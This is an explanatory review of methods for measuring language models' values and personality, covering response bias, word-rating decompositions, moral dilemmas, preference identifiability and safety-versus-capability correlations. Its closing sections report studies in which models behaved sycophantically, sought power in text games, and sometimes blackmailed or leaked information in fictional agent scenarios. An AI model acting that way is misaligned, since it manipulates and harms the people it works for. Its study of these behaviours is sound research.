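Meyer and colleagues tested personality and risk preference, and they leave open whether their results hold in other domains. The equations cannot separate trait from bias in scores on the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which Song and colleagues used, because it has no reverse-keyed items.

A ranking of values within one model is safer than a raw score, because a model that rates everything highly looks more benevolent on raw scores than one that uses the middle of the scale. Suppose a model's ratings without any bias would be 4 for benevolence, 3 for security and 2 for power. A bias of +1 changes them to 5, 4 and 3, but the order stays the same. Schwartz recommends subtracting each respondent's average rating to remove this kind of bias. The correction can fail when the bias is larger, because the scale ends at 6. A bias of +3 would push both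 benevolence and security to 6 and erase the difference between them.

Moral dilemmas provide a more direct test. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, studied ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using different reasoning settings and a temperature of 1. In each of twenty dilemmas, one course of action broke a moral rule or caused harm for the greater good, and the other followed the rule. Huang asked whether the model approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it. Let $p_+$ be the probability of favoring the greater-good course when "yes" expresses that choice, and $p_-$ the probability when "no" does. The stance $z$ and the bias $b$ are

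$$z=p_++p_--1 \qquad\qquad b=p_+-p_-$$

The sum now gives the stance and the difference gives the bias, because both probabilities refer to the same course of action. Suppose a model says yes to "Do you approve?" 90% of the time and yes to "Do you oppose?" 70% of the time. Then $p_+$ is 0.9 and $p_-$ is 0.3. The pair gives a weak stance of 0.2 and a bias toward "yes" of 0.6, whereas the first question alone would suggest firm approval.

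All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed some bias of this general kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, mostly because it favored the word "no". GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08 in the same comparison, but with neutral labels and every order balanced, it had a preference of 0.42 for affirmative verdicts. Newer models therefore still have response bias, and sampling at a higher temperature doesn't remove it.

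But Huang also found stable stances despite the bias. The models rated both courses of action in 24 equivalent formats, and the stance usually varied by only about 0.14 from one format to another. When the models stated a decision in their own words and another model classified it, the results closely followed the ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas. This is hard to reconcile with the broad claim that models have nothing stable to measure, but it fits better with the narrower finding about differences between models, because most of the models ordered the dilemmas similarly. The stance scores also have no guaranteed common unit, so a 0.4 from one model may not mean the same as a 0.4 from another.

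Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), who measure cultural values, are more skeptical of the method itself. In *GYROval*, they tested twenty models on 224 scenarios, each with two defensible options. One set contrasts sacred with secular values, and the other contrasts obedience with personal freedom. They argue that the reverse-keying statistics do not apply to such choices, since there is no scale midpoint and neither option negates the other. This objection seems too strong, because Meyer and colleagues used the same equations for gambles by recording which position held the risky option, and a researcher could likewise present each scenario in both orders.

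Didenko and colleagues accept the underlying warning, and their own benchmark shows why it matters. In 141 items, a word-based check could identify which option raises a model's score, and that option came second in 129 of them. The main study kept the order fixed, so a model that tended to pick the second option would score higher on both dimensions. A pilot study found no substantial order effects, but its records do not include the number of items or the size of the effects. The ranking of models held up fairly well across topics, roles, temperatures, and English and Russian versions. However, a constant tendency to pick the second option would also persist across these changes, because none of them reverses the order.

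### What reverse keying leaves in the score

The trait estimate includes anything that pushes forward and reverse items in opposite directions, such as a tendency to give answers that look good. A model trained to seem calm will disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool", especially since the wording makes the purpose of the test easy to recognize. Meyer and colleagues state that social desirability counts as trait in their analysis. Model B's trait estimate of 4.2 in the table could therefore reflect a real trait or a tendency to give the most admirable answers.

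Social desirability therefore needs a separate test. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave models the same questionnaire with instructions either to answer honestly or to make a good impression. The shift between the two conditions measures how far a model can move toward socially preferred answers. But a small shift is ambiguous, because the "honest" answers may already be so flattering that they can't become much more so.

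The problem also appears when models answer on behalf of people. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) studies simulated human respondents, some played by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, who rate motives in a scenario. Its title states its main finding. A model that describes other people's motives too favorably may do the same for its own, but the study used persona prompts, so it is only indirect evidence about a model's default answers.

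Reverse keying also fails to correct for narrow use of the scale. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer a workplace survey as 263 real Lithuanian employees, or as samples of them. The models' answers varied less within each respondent, with a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for the people. If Model B used only half of its normal range around the midpoint, its means would change from 4.2 and 1.8 to 3.6 and 2.4. The equations would then give a trait of 3.6 and a bias of zero, so the model would appear to have less of the trait although only its use of the scale had changed. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such habits and that adding them would require more demanding tests.

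### Faulty tests or models without traits

The cause of the bias is still unclear. A simple tendency to agree would push all models in the same direction, but Meyer and colleagues found that some leaned toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested an older generation of models, found that they leaned toward "no" even when "no" meant agreement. Sycophancy is therefore a poor explanation. The biases are also stable within a model, particularly within one questionnaire, so they are not random errors.

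Shao and colleagues repeated each test five times in Chinese and English and found the answers consistent enough to identify the model. They conclude that a profile reflects the model but also depends on context. Their result rules out the idea that profiles are mostly noise, but it does not answer Meyer and colleagues, because a model's characteristic bias could identify it just as well as its traits could.

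Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the problem is in the tests or in the models. Human questionnaires contain statements such as "I like to go to parties", which may make no sense for a system without a body. If such statements are the problem, better tests might reveal stable traits. Alternatively, models may have few lasting dispositions beyond those that training gives them, such as helpfulness, because their behavior depends heavily on context. Meyer and colleagues warn against accepting this second explanation too soon.

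Some evidence suggests that the tests themselves shape the profiles. Shao and colleagues found that about 25% of the extraversion items and 27% of the emotional stability items in one questionnaire produced no valid answer, compared with less than 3.4% of items on dominance, moral disengagement and similar topics. Models seem better able to judge what is acceptable than to describe a social life they do not have. This gives some hope for tests of values, which often ask for such judgments. But the invalid responses include refusals and formatting errors, and a valid answer can still be biased.

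Evidence from models' decisions also suggests that better tests could find something stable. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared how models acted on perceived danger in very different tasks, including drone navigation and medical triage. For most models, the tendency to be more cautious or more daring than others carried over between tasks. This challenges the artifact view, because Meyer and colleagues found that response bias was less stable between types of test than within them. The result would be more convincing if it also held with the order of the actions reversed. If the cautious actions always came first, a model that tended to choose from one end of the list could appear to have a consistent attitude to risk.

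Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on only half the items, an easy experiment that could help settle the matter for questionnaires. Reversing it on every item did not restore consistency. If the bias is toward a position or label, reversing half the items would make it push half the answers up and half down, and the average would be closer to the trait. If the bias is toward agreement itself, moving the labels would make no difference, and the test would still need statements with opposite meanings.

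## The view that the right design can isolate what is distinctive in a model

A balanced questionnaire can remove a response bias, but it still reduces each model to one average score per trait. Kriegmair and Wulff compare individual answers instead. If one model rates "debt" unusually high for morality and another does the same for "sport", a general tendency to give high ratings cannot explain the difference, because that would raise the ratings of both words equally.

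In their study, published in April 2026, ten open models rated 107,083 words on 14 scales. The scales come from research on how people process language, and each measures one quality of a word, such as how concrete, funny, masculine or positive it is. The models had between 14 and 235 billion parameters and included versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss. Each model rated every word five times per scale at a temperature of 1, seeing one word at a time, which produced about 74.9 million ratings in total. The researchers preferred words to questionnaire items because the items were meant for people describing themselves, and because such a large vocabulary touches on almost any situation.

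### Four parts of a rating

Kriegmair and Wulff treat each rating as an overall average plus four influences:

$$y_{ijk}=\mu+\tau_i+\beta_j+\iota_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $y_{ijk}$ is the $k$-th rating that model $j$ gives to word $i$, and $\mu$ is the average of all ratings on the scale. The shared judgment $\tau_i$ is how far the models' average rating of the word lies above or below $\mu$. The offset $\beta_j$ is how far the model's average rating lies above or below $\mu$. The deviation $\iota_{ij}$ is specific to this combination of model and word, and the noise $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ varies between repetitions.

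Suppose two models rate how strongly three words relate to morality, on a scale from 1 to 7, and always repeat the same answers.

| | "Oath" | "Debt" | "Sport" | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Model B | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Word average | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The overall average is 4, so Model A has an offset of +1 and Model B has −1. The shared judgment of "debt" is −1, so without a deviation Model A would rate it 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. It gives 5, a deviation of +1. The prediction for Model A on "sport" is also 4, but it gives 3, a deviation of −1. Model B has the opposite deviations. Both models rate "sport" 3, which is one point lower than predicted for Model A and one point higher than predicted for Model B. The offsets explain all of the two-point difference between their ratings of "oath".

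The repetitions are needed to tell deviations from noise. If Model A rates "debt" 5 every time, its deviation is stable. If it gives 2, 7, 4, 7 and 5, the average is the same but could easily be luck. *DEPART* (2026), which analyzes benchmark scores in many languages, leaves out the interaction of model, benchmark and language because, with one observation per combination, it could not be separated from noise.

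### How much is distinctive

Kriegmair and Wulff found that, averaged across the 14 scales, shared judgments account for 32.1% of the variance and deviations for 16.9%. Offsets and noise make up the remaining 51%. The share for deviations ranges from 4.8% for valence (how positive or negative a word is) to 34.0% for gender association.

To check that the method does not itself create deviations, the researchers simulated 100 datasets for each scale with the same amounts of shared judgment, offset and noise as the real data, but no deviations. When they fitted the full equation to the simulated data, deviations accounted for less than 0.033% of the variance. The real deviations are therefore not a statistical accident. However, with about 5.4 million ratings per scale, even a small and uninteresting difference between models would pass this test if it were consistent.

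A second analysis is more informative. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted each model's deviations on one scale from its own deviations on the other 13, and then from another model's deviations on those 13. The specificity ratio of model $j$ compares the two:

$$S_j=\frac{R^2_{\text{own}}}{\text{average } R^2_{\text{other models}}}$$

$R^2$ is the share of variance that a prediction explains. The ratios ranged from 1.74 to 3.43, compared with 1.16 to 1.49 for the raw ratings, which still contain the judgments that all models share. A model's deviations therefore form a pattern across scales that is partly specific to that model.

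The ratio does not show how strong the pattern is. A ratio of 3 could mean that a model's own deviations explain 30% of the variance and another model's explain 10%, or that the figures are 3% and 1%. Some of the scales also overlap. Two estimate the age at which people learn a word, so a model that expects children to learn "mortgage" early will probably deviate on both.

The equation also removes only response habits that add the same amount to every rating. Suppose a model exaggerates, so that its ratings lie $a_j$ times as far from the middle as those of a typical model. It will rate high words too high and low words too low, and the equation will give deviations of $(a_j-1)\tau_i$. But if all deviations came from stretching or compressing the scale, they would follow the same shared judgments in every model. One model's deviations would then predict another's about as well as its own,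 and the ratio would be close to 1. Exaggeration may therefore explain part of the 16.9%, but probably not all of it.

### How this fits with the artifact finding

Wulff also co-wrote the questionnaire study by Meyer and colleagues, which attributes 81 to 90% of the variation between models to response bias. The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Meyer and colleagues compared averages over many items, where a deviation of +1 on one item cancels a deviation of −1 on another. Each model also answered each item only once, so any stable deviation is part of the noise in their equation. Models can therefore have very similar average traits and still disagree about many individual items. *Personality Without Persons?* found very similar averages in a much larger group of 244 models, where differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in Big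 Five scores.

Meyer and colleagues describe the word-rating study as a first step toward better measurement. Its labels need care, though, because Kriegmair and Wulff call the offset "bias" and the deviation "idiosyncrasy", while psychologists often treat the offset as the trait and the deviation as error. Lakey (2016) explains in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* that a personality trait traditionally means a person's offset, and that deviations on single items count as measurement error in the theory of test reliability. Deviations can also be psychologically real. In 22 samples of people who rated their anxiety in situations such as giving a speech or receiving a police summons, person-by-situation deviations accounted for 17% of the variance and personal offsets for 8%.

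The arithmetic alone cannot show whether an offset is a bias or a trait. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* discusses the same ambiguity in human raters. Someone who gives every voice a high attractiveness score may really like most voices, or may just tend to use the top of the scale. That study therefore counts only the deviations as personal taste. This is cautious, but it discards any real preference that applies to everything a person rates.

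This matters for language models because offsets were especially large on the morality scale. One model may connect more of life with morality than another does, or it may agree more readily. Without reverse-keyed statements, the ratings can't distinguish these explanations. The valence ratings are better protected because the researchers asked separately how positive and how negative each word was, then subtracted one answer from the other, which cancels a general tendency to give high ratings.

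### From distinctive to valued

Even the morality ratings are weak evidence of what a model considers right. Kriegmair and Wulff asked the models how strongly they agreed that they associate a word with morality, rules or anything else that guides their behavior. A model could reasonably give both "murder" and "charity" a 7. A model can also rate "honesty" and "loyalty" as equally positive and still favor one when a friend asks it to lie. None of the 14 scales involved such a choice.

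Valence comes closest to a judgment of good and bad, and it has the smallest share of deviations. Gender association has the largest, but it concerns stereotypes more than preferences. So the evidence for individuality is weakest on the scale most relevant to values. Defenders of the method can reasonably reply that the 4.8% is a share of the total, so it may be small because the models agree strongly about most words, even if they really disagree about a few. They can also reply that differences in values may concern only a few words, such as "abortion" or "monarchy", which hardly affect an average over 107,083.

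A deviation can also come from a misunderstanding. If one model takes "seal" to mean the animal and another takes it to mean a stamp, they will rate it differently for sound and touch. The mistake would be stable over five repetitions and would affect several scales, so it would count as a coherent fingerprint. Some scales, such as the age at which children learn a word, have a factual answer, and a model's errors on these also count as individuality.

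Other deviations may reflect associations in the training text. A model trained on many old sailing manuals might rate "knot" as masculine. Values can also come from training text, so such a deviation could still reflect a value if the association affects what the model favors. Ratings of isolated words do not test this. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the deviations persist in context and whether they predict behavior.

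Research on people gives a reason to test this. Lakey describes questionnaires on perceived social support that psychologists developed to measure how much help people got from friends and family. Deviations specific to one person and one helper are replicable and account for 62% of the variance in these ratings. Yet later studies found that the ratings were not closely related to the help people received. They were much more closely related to how similar people thought the helper was to them in attitudes and values.

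The models may also share a value. If all ten favored honesty over loyalty to the same degree, the preference would appear in the shared judgments, and no model would deviate from them on this point. The method can help compare models, but it can't give a complete list of any one model's values.

### What a test of values would need

The decomposition would need items that set values against each other before it could test values. The paired moral violations that Wasson and colleagues used are a possible starting point.

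It would also need several dilemmas for each conflict. A value should hold across situations, but the word-rating equation has no term for that, because each $\iota_{ij}$ belongs to a single item. Suppose $y_{ijk}$ records whether the model chose honesty or loyalty in dilemma $i$, and the test contains other groups of dilemmas about other conflicts. The equation could then be

$$y_{ijk}=\mu+\tau_i+\beta_j+\gamma_{jv}+\iota_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ijk}$$

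where $v$ is the conflict to which dilemma $i$ belongs. The new term $\gamma_{jv}$ is how much more or less model $j$ favors honesty over loyalty than other models do, across all the dilemmas about that conflict. This is much closer to a difference in values. What remains in $\iota_{ij}$ is the model's reaction to one particular story.

The wording has to vary as well. Van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, examined how four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged interpersonal conflicts when the evaluation procedure changed, for example by moving the instructions or removing the forced choice. Only 35.7% of the combinations of model and scenario received the same verdict under all three procedures. An analysis based on one procedure would treat much of this instability as a stable feature of the model.

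*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) includes the wording in the decomposition as another source of variance. The method requires all versions of a prompt to measure the same thing, so the task and the answer format must stay fixed. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) goes further and combines every person with every model, prompt template and answer format. It then calculates how dependable a score is after averaging over these conditions. A similar calculation for values, leaving out the noise, would be

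$$G=\frac{\sigma_\gamma^2}{\sigma_\gamma^2+\sigma_\iota^2/n+\sigma_\omega^2/w}$$

where $n$ is the number of dilemmas per conflict, $w$ is the number of wordings, and $\sigma_\omega^2$ measures how much the wording changes a model's preference between the two values. Suppose the variances are 0.1 for the value, 0.4 for single dilemmas and 0.2 for wording. With one dilemma and one wording, $G$ is only 0.14. Twenty dilemmas in the same wording raise it to 0.31, and five wordings of each raise it to 0.63. Adding dilemmas cannot make up for a single wording.

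### How close dilemma studies have come

No study seems to have applied this full design to models' answers to dilemmas. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) fits crossed random effects to answers to moral dilemmas, but those answers come from 132 human participants. Each participant saw only one version of a scenario, so the analysis can't separate a stable personal reaction to a dilemma from chance.

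*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) shows why the score should record what a model chooses. It graded models' explanations by stage of moral reasoning, and the grades hardly changed across six dilemmas. The average grade was 5.61 for the trolley problem and 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food. The paper interprets this as a fixed way of talking about morality. If researchers used such grades in the equation above, a consistent writing style could look like a consistent value.

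Huang has come closest by putting the same dilemmas to every model in many equivalent formats. The results support the emphasis on wording, since typically only 9.8% of the variance between formats came from random differences between repetitions. Asking the same question again therefore reveals little about the rest.

Huang also found a candidate for a distinctive value. Most models ordered the dilemmas similarly, but Gemini 3 Flash reversed the order on several that involve sacrificing some people for the greater good. On "Rwanda", its stance was +0.99, nearly full support for the sacrifice, while the average across models was −0.67. A misread scale does not explain this, because the model switched from high to low numbers when Huang reversed the scale, and it also chose the sacrifice when it answered in its own words. In its explanations, it consistently gave more weight to outcomes than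 other models did. This check covered only about 20 responses, but they are much better evidence of a value than a word rating, because the model chose between outcomes and gave reasons that fit the choice.

The stance was less stable when the context changed. In an earlier round, Huang had queried Gemini 3 Flash through software that added hidden context to the questions. The stances from that round correlated at only 0.70 with the later ones and differed from them by an average of 0.34 on the scale from −1 to 1. The decomposition would therefore have to vary the context too before it could attribute the difference to the model alone.

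## The view that behavior cannot separate values from ability

A preference may not be a value even if it stays the same across every change of wording and context. A model may recommend a risky course in every version of a dilemma because it gives the danger less weight than other models do, or because it fails to recognize the danger. Repeating the test more carefully does not distinguish these explanations, since a model can overlook a danger as consistently as it can discount one.

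Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a formal version of this worry. They asked whether a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do, given that people make systematic mistakes. Their proofs use nothing specific to people, so they also apply to language models.

### One behavior, many explanations

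In the theorem, a *policy* specifies what an agent does in every situation. A *reward function* gives the value the agent places on each action in each situation. A *planner* turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's skill, ignorance and bias. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out which planner and reward function produced it.

Armstrong and Mindermann show in Theorem 1 that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. They prove this in one line by choosing a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the policy.

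In the earlier example of the worker in conflict with a boss, suppose a model can only advise confronting the boss or staying quiet, and it always advises confrontation. At least three very simple pairs of planner and reward explain this behavior.

| Planner | Reward for "confront" | Reward for "stay quiet" | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always advises confrontation | 0 | 0 | The model has a habit and no values |
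| Picks the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | The model values whatever it does and never errs |
| Picks the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | The model dislikes whatever it does and always errs |

Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate. The planner in the first row would also fit the same behavior if paired with a reward of 1 for staying quiet, so behavior alone cannot rule out any reward function.

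A fourth kind of pair is more troubling because it starts from a sensible explanation. Suppose the model wants the worker to keep the job but wrongly expects bosses to respect directness. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives a second explanation, in which the model wants the worker to lose the job but always pursues the opposite of what it values. The two reversals cancel, so the advice is the same under both explanations.

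More observation cannot settle the matter, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent does in every situation. The ambiguity is harmless for predicting this one model, since the competing pairs make identical predictions. It matters when the planner changes and the reward does not. If further training taught the kind but naive adviser how bosses react, it would start to recommend caution, while a model that valued confrontation for its own sake would not. Developers regularly replace models with more capable ones, so they have reason to care which explanation is right.

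### Why the simplest explanation is no better

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. Any pair that fits the behavior determines the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs add almost nothing to the policy, so they are close to the minimum possible complexity. The sign-flipped pair adds two minus signs to the sensible explanation, which makes it only slightly more complex.

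Theorem 1 and the fit of the three degenerate pairs have complete proofs. The proofs of the two simplicity results assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number take little code. Without that assumption, someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character "0". How to define a reasonable language is an open problem.

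The final step is a conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence about people. A full account of human bias would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behavior.

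This evidence may not apply to language models, whose biases could be fewer or easier to describe. If so, a simplicity test might rule out the degenerate pairs, but it would still not rule out the sign-flipped pair, which is about as simple as the original whether or not the conjecture is true.

### The same ambiguity in choice models

Studies of model preferences avoid the extreme cases by assuming a particular kind of planner, one that usually picks the better option and does so more reliably when the difference is large. A common version is the logistic choice model:

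$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\sigma(\beta\,\Delta u),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $\Delta u$ is the utility gap between the options, and $\beta$ is the sensitivity, meaning how closely choices follow utility. A sensitivity of 2 and a gap of 0.5 give a probability of 0.73, and so do a sensitivity of 0.5 and a gap of 2, because the probability depends only on their product. Choice probabilities therefore can't distinguish a careful model with a mild preference from an erratic model with a strong one.

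The sign-flipped pair, a sensitivity of −2 and a gap of −0.5, also gives 0.73. Researchers exclude it by requiring $\beta$ to be zero or positive, which is a reasonable assumption but one that choices cannot confirm.

Helzner (2026) proves in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* that multiplying every utility by a number and dividing the sensitivity by the same number leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. Helzner fixes the scale by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. This is harmless within one model because it preserves the order of the outcomes and the relative size of the gaps between them. But in a comparison of two models, any difference in how much they care overall appears as a difference in sensitivity.

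Differences in belief can also hide differences in values. Suppose one model puts the risk of dismissal after a confrontation at 10% and rates the harm of losing the job at 8. Another puts the risk at 40% and the harm at 2. The expected harm is 0.8 for both, so they give the same advice, although the first gives four times as much weight to losing the job.

Helzner tested how well a statistical model could recover an agent's sensitivity, beliefs and utilities from simulated choices. The 90% intervals for sensitivity contained the true value in 45 of 50 simulations, but the estimates of beliefs and utilities were imprecise. Adding gambles with stated probabilities makes the utilities recoverable in principle, because the agent no longer has to rely on its own beliefs about those probabilities. But with the same total number of choices, adding them narrowed the intervals for utilities by less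 than 1%. The remedy is therefore sound, but it may need far more data than a typical study collects.

Access to a model's internal scores does not remove the ambiguity either. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments. For open models, they read the logits, the raw scores that determine the probability of each possible next word or symbol, to find exactly how much randomness comes from sampling. But their equation treats a logit as utility multiplied by an unknown scale factor, plus a constant, so a large difference in logits could come from either a large utility gap or a large scale factor.

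### Assumptions, checks and stakes

People do successfully infer what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is consistent with the theorem because people must share *normative assumptions* about what is rational and what others are likely to value, which observation alone cannot supply. On this view, a value profile can be informative, but only together with a claim about how the model makes decisions. The practical disagreement is about which claims are plausible. Researchers who assume near-perfect rationality will count every systematic mistake as a value, while those who assume too little rationality cannot rule out the hostile adviser.

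Comprehension checks can test part of such a claim. Buchanan and Foster included investments with a lower return and a higher risk than another option, and the models almost always rejected them. A model that had not understood the figures probably wouldn't have done this. But the check still depends on an assumption about values, because an agent that enjoyed risk might understand the figures and still choose the inferior investment.

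Models that passed the check could still have unstable preferences. Moving an option to another position could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster argue that a model can reason well and still choose incoherently, because reasoning alone does not settle a conflict between competing aims.

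Researchers could ask models separately what each action in a dilemma would lead to. If two models predict the same risk that a worker will be dismissed but give the worker opposite advice, a difference in foresight is less likely to explain the disagreement. It could still be the explanation, since a model may state a risk correctly when asked but not take it into account when giving advice.

Varying the stakes also helps by locating the point where a model is indifferent between two options. Suppose a model is indifferent between keeping two tokens and giving them up for one unit of environmental benefit. The utility gap is then zero, so the logistic formula gives a probability of 0.5 at any sensitivity. The indifference point therefore gives the exchange rate, two tokens per unit, while the sensitivity determines how sharply choices change around that point. A systematic misunderstanding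 can still move the point. If the same model treated the benefit as half its stated size, it would switch at one token and appear to care half as much about the environment.

### Estimating values and mistakes together

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated preferences and decision errors at the same time. They tested three open models of about 30 billion parameters: Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. Each model played three games with a scripted partner whose rule was in the prompt. Players contribute to a common good in the first game, must contribute enough to avert a possible loss in the second, and draw on a shared resource that can run out in the third. A game lasted one to five rounds, and in each round the model chose a number from 0 to 10.

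The utility of a final outcome is

$$U=\frac{1}{B}\Big\{\theta_m\big[(1-\theta_a)X+\theta_aY\big]-\theta_{eq}|X-Y|+\theta_{env}E\Big\}$$

where $X$ is the model's payoff, $Y$ is the partner's payoff and $E$ is the environmental result. The weight $\theta_m$ measures concern for money, and $\theta_a$ is the share of that concern that goes to the partner. A positive $\theta_{eq}$ means that the model dislikes inequality, and $\theta_{env}$ measures concern for the environment. The constant $B$ is 10, the number of tokens a player receives each round. The sizes of $\theta_m$, $\theta_{eq}$ and $\theta_{env}$ must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would be indistinguishable from more precise choices.

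Five more parameters describe how the model turns these preferences into actions.

| Parameter | What it describes |
|---|---|
| $\beta$ | How closely choices follow the calculated value of each action |
| $\delta$ | How much weight later rounds receive |
| $\omega$ | How often the model looks only one round ahead |
| $b$ | A tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action |
| $\epsilon$ | How often the model chooses at random |

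In any given situation, the probability of action $a$ is then

$$P(a)=\frac{\epsilon}{11}+(1-\epsilon)\big[\omega\,q_{\text{short}}(a)+(1-\omega)\,q_{\text{long}}(a)\big]$$

where $q_{\text{long}}$ comes from planning over all remaining rounds, $q_{\text{short}}$ comes from planning one round ahead, and 11 is the number of available actions. Both include $\beta$ and $b$.

A low contribution could come from little concern for the partner or from a failure to look ahead. The method searches for combinations of preferences and errors that make the observed choices likely, and the uncertainty in its estimates reflects the fact that different combinations can explain the same choices. To make the explanations easier to tell apart, Abels and colleagues used 500 scenarios per game, varying the number of rounds, the payoffs and the environmental stakes. They also assumed that models mostly plan ahead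 and choose precisely, unless the data suggested otherwise. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

To test whether the method could recover assigned weights, the researchers gave the models persona prompts, 23 of which had numerical targets. The estimates correlated with the targets at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game. The method separated extreme characters well but moderate ones poorly. Its average estimates of the money weight were 0.47 for a target of one third and 0.48 for a target of one half. A persona that cared only about the environment received an average environmental weight of 0.98 in the game about averting a loss, but 0.42 in the game about the shared resource.

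These misses are hard to interpret because the model may have failed to follow its persona, or the method may have misread its choices. Testing the method on simulated players with known parameters, like those in Helzner's study, could distinguish these explanations, but Abels and colleagues tested recovery only against the personas.

Their predictions provide better support for the approach. The joint model predicted new choices better than a version that used the target preferences and estimated only the errors, and better than one that estimated preferences but assumed near-perfect planning. Parameters estimated in one game usually predicted the action chosen in another at least as accurately as assuming ideal play with the target preferences did.

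The researchers also compared the games with 15 separate economic choice tests. Without a persona, the models' test choices implied that they cared about as much for the other person's payoff as for their own. In the games, their concern for the partner was close to zero. Poor planning over several rounds could explain this difference, so the researchers looked at final rounds, which require no planning ahead. The models still earned more for themselves than the tests predicted. This rules out poor multi-round planning as the only cause, though a model could also misjudge the payoffs within a single round.

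Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating preferences and decision-making jointly does not uniquely separate them. Better predictions cannot separate them either, because a sign-flipped version of their model would predict every choice equally well.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) takes another approach, based on how abilities and tendencies affect performance. More ability should always help, while a tendency can be too weak or too strong. For example, a model that is too willing to answer will invent replies to unanswerable questions, and one that is too reluctant will leave easy questions blank. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) marks the range on each test item within which a tendency produces the desired behavior, then estimates how strong the model's tendency is. This can help separate willingness from knowledge, but someone has to decide which behavior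 is desired, which is harder when two good values conflict.

Another possibility is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and stays in against Bob. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she is ahead, or she may want Bob to win and judge from his confident play that he will. An observer could distinguish these cases by checking whether her decision procedure contains a high or a low estimate of her chance of winning. This works only if the observer correctly identifies which part of the procedure represents that estimate. The linear probes that Mazeika and colleagues used face the same difficulty, since internal activity that predicts a choice need not represent how much the model values the outcome.

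### Safety scores and capability

Most published comparisons include neither a joint model nor internal evidence, but researchers can at least check whether the scores rise with general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed an influential version of this check in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put every benchmark on the same scale and extracted the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. It captured 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then correlated this score with the models' results on safety benchmarks, scored so that higher meant safer.

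The correlation with general ability was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests moral judgment, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common misconceptions. The average correlation between capability benchmarks was 0.68. A high ETHICS score was therefore little evidence of values beyond general ability.

By contrast, benchmarks of behavioral tendencies correlated negatively with capability, at −0.50 for MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking behavior in text adventures, and −0.67 for resistance to sycophancy. Ren and colleagues describe these correlations as low because they were worried that developers would present gains in capability as gains in safety. The −0.67 should also concern anyone trying to isolate a value, because it means the more capable models in this group were generally more sycophantic.

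Later results vary more. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. But LMArena ratings measure ability imperfectly. Ren and colleagues found that an earlier version of the ratings correlated at 0.62 with their capability score.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to identify unsafe behavior in records of agents' actions, and its correlation with capability depended on the scoring method. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated with the knowledge test MMLU at 0.71, but the share of safe records that a model correctly recognized correlated at only 0.16. Researchers could therefore use the same answers to reach opposite conclusions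 about whether R-Judge measures capability.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaking information in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, the avoidance rate correlated with capability at −0.44, which suggests that more capable models behaved worse. With 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16.

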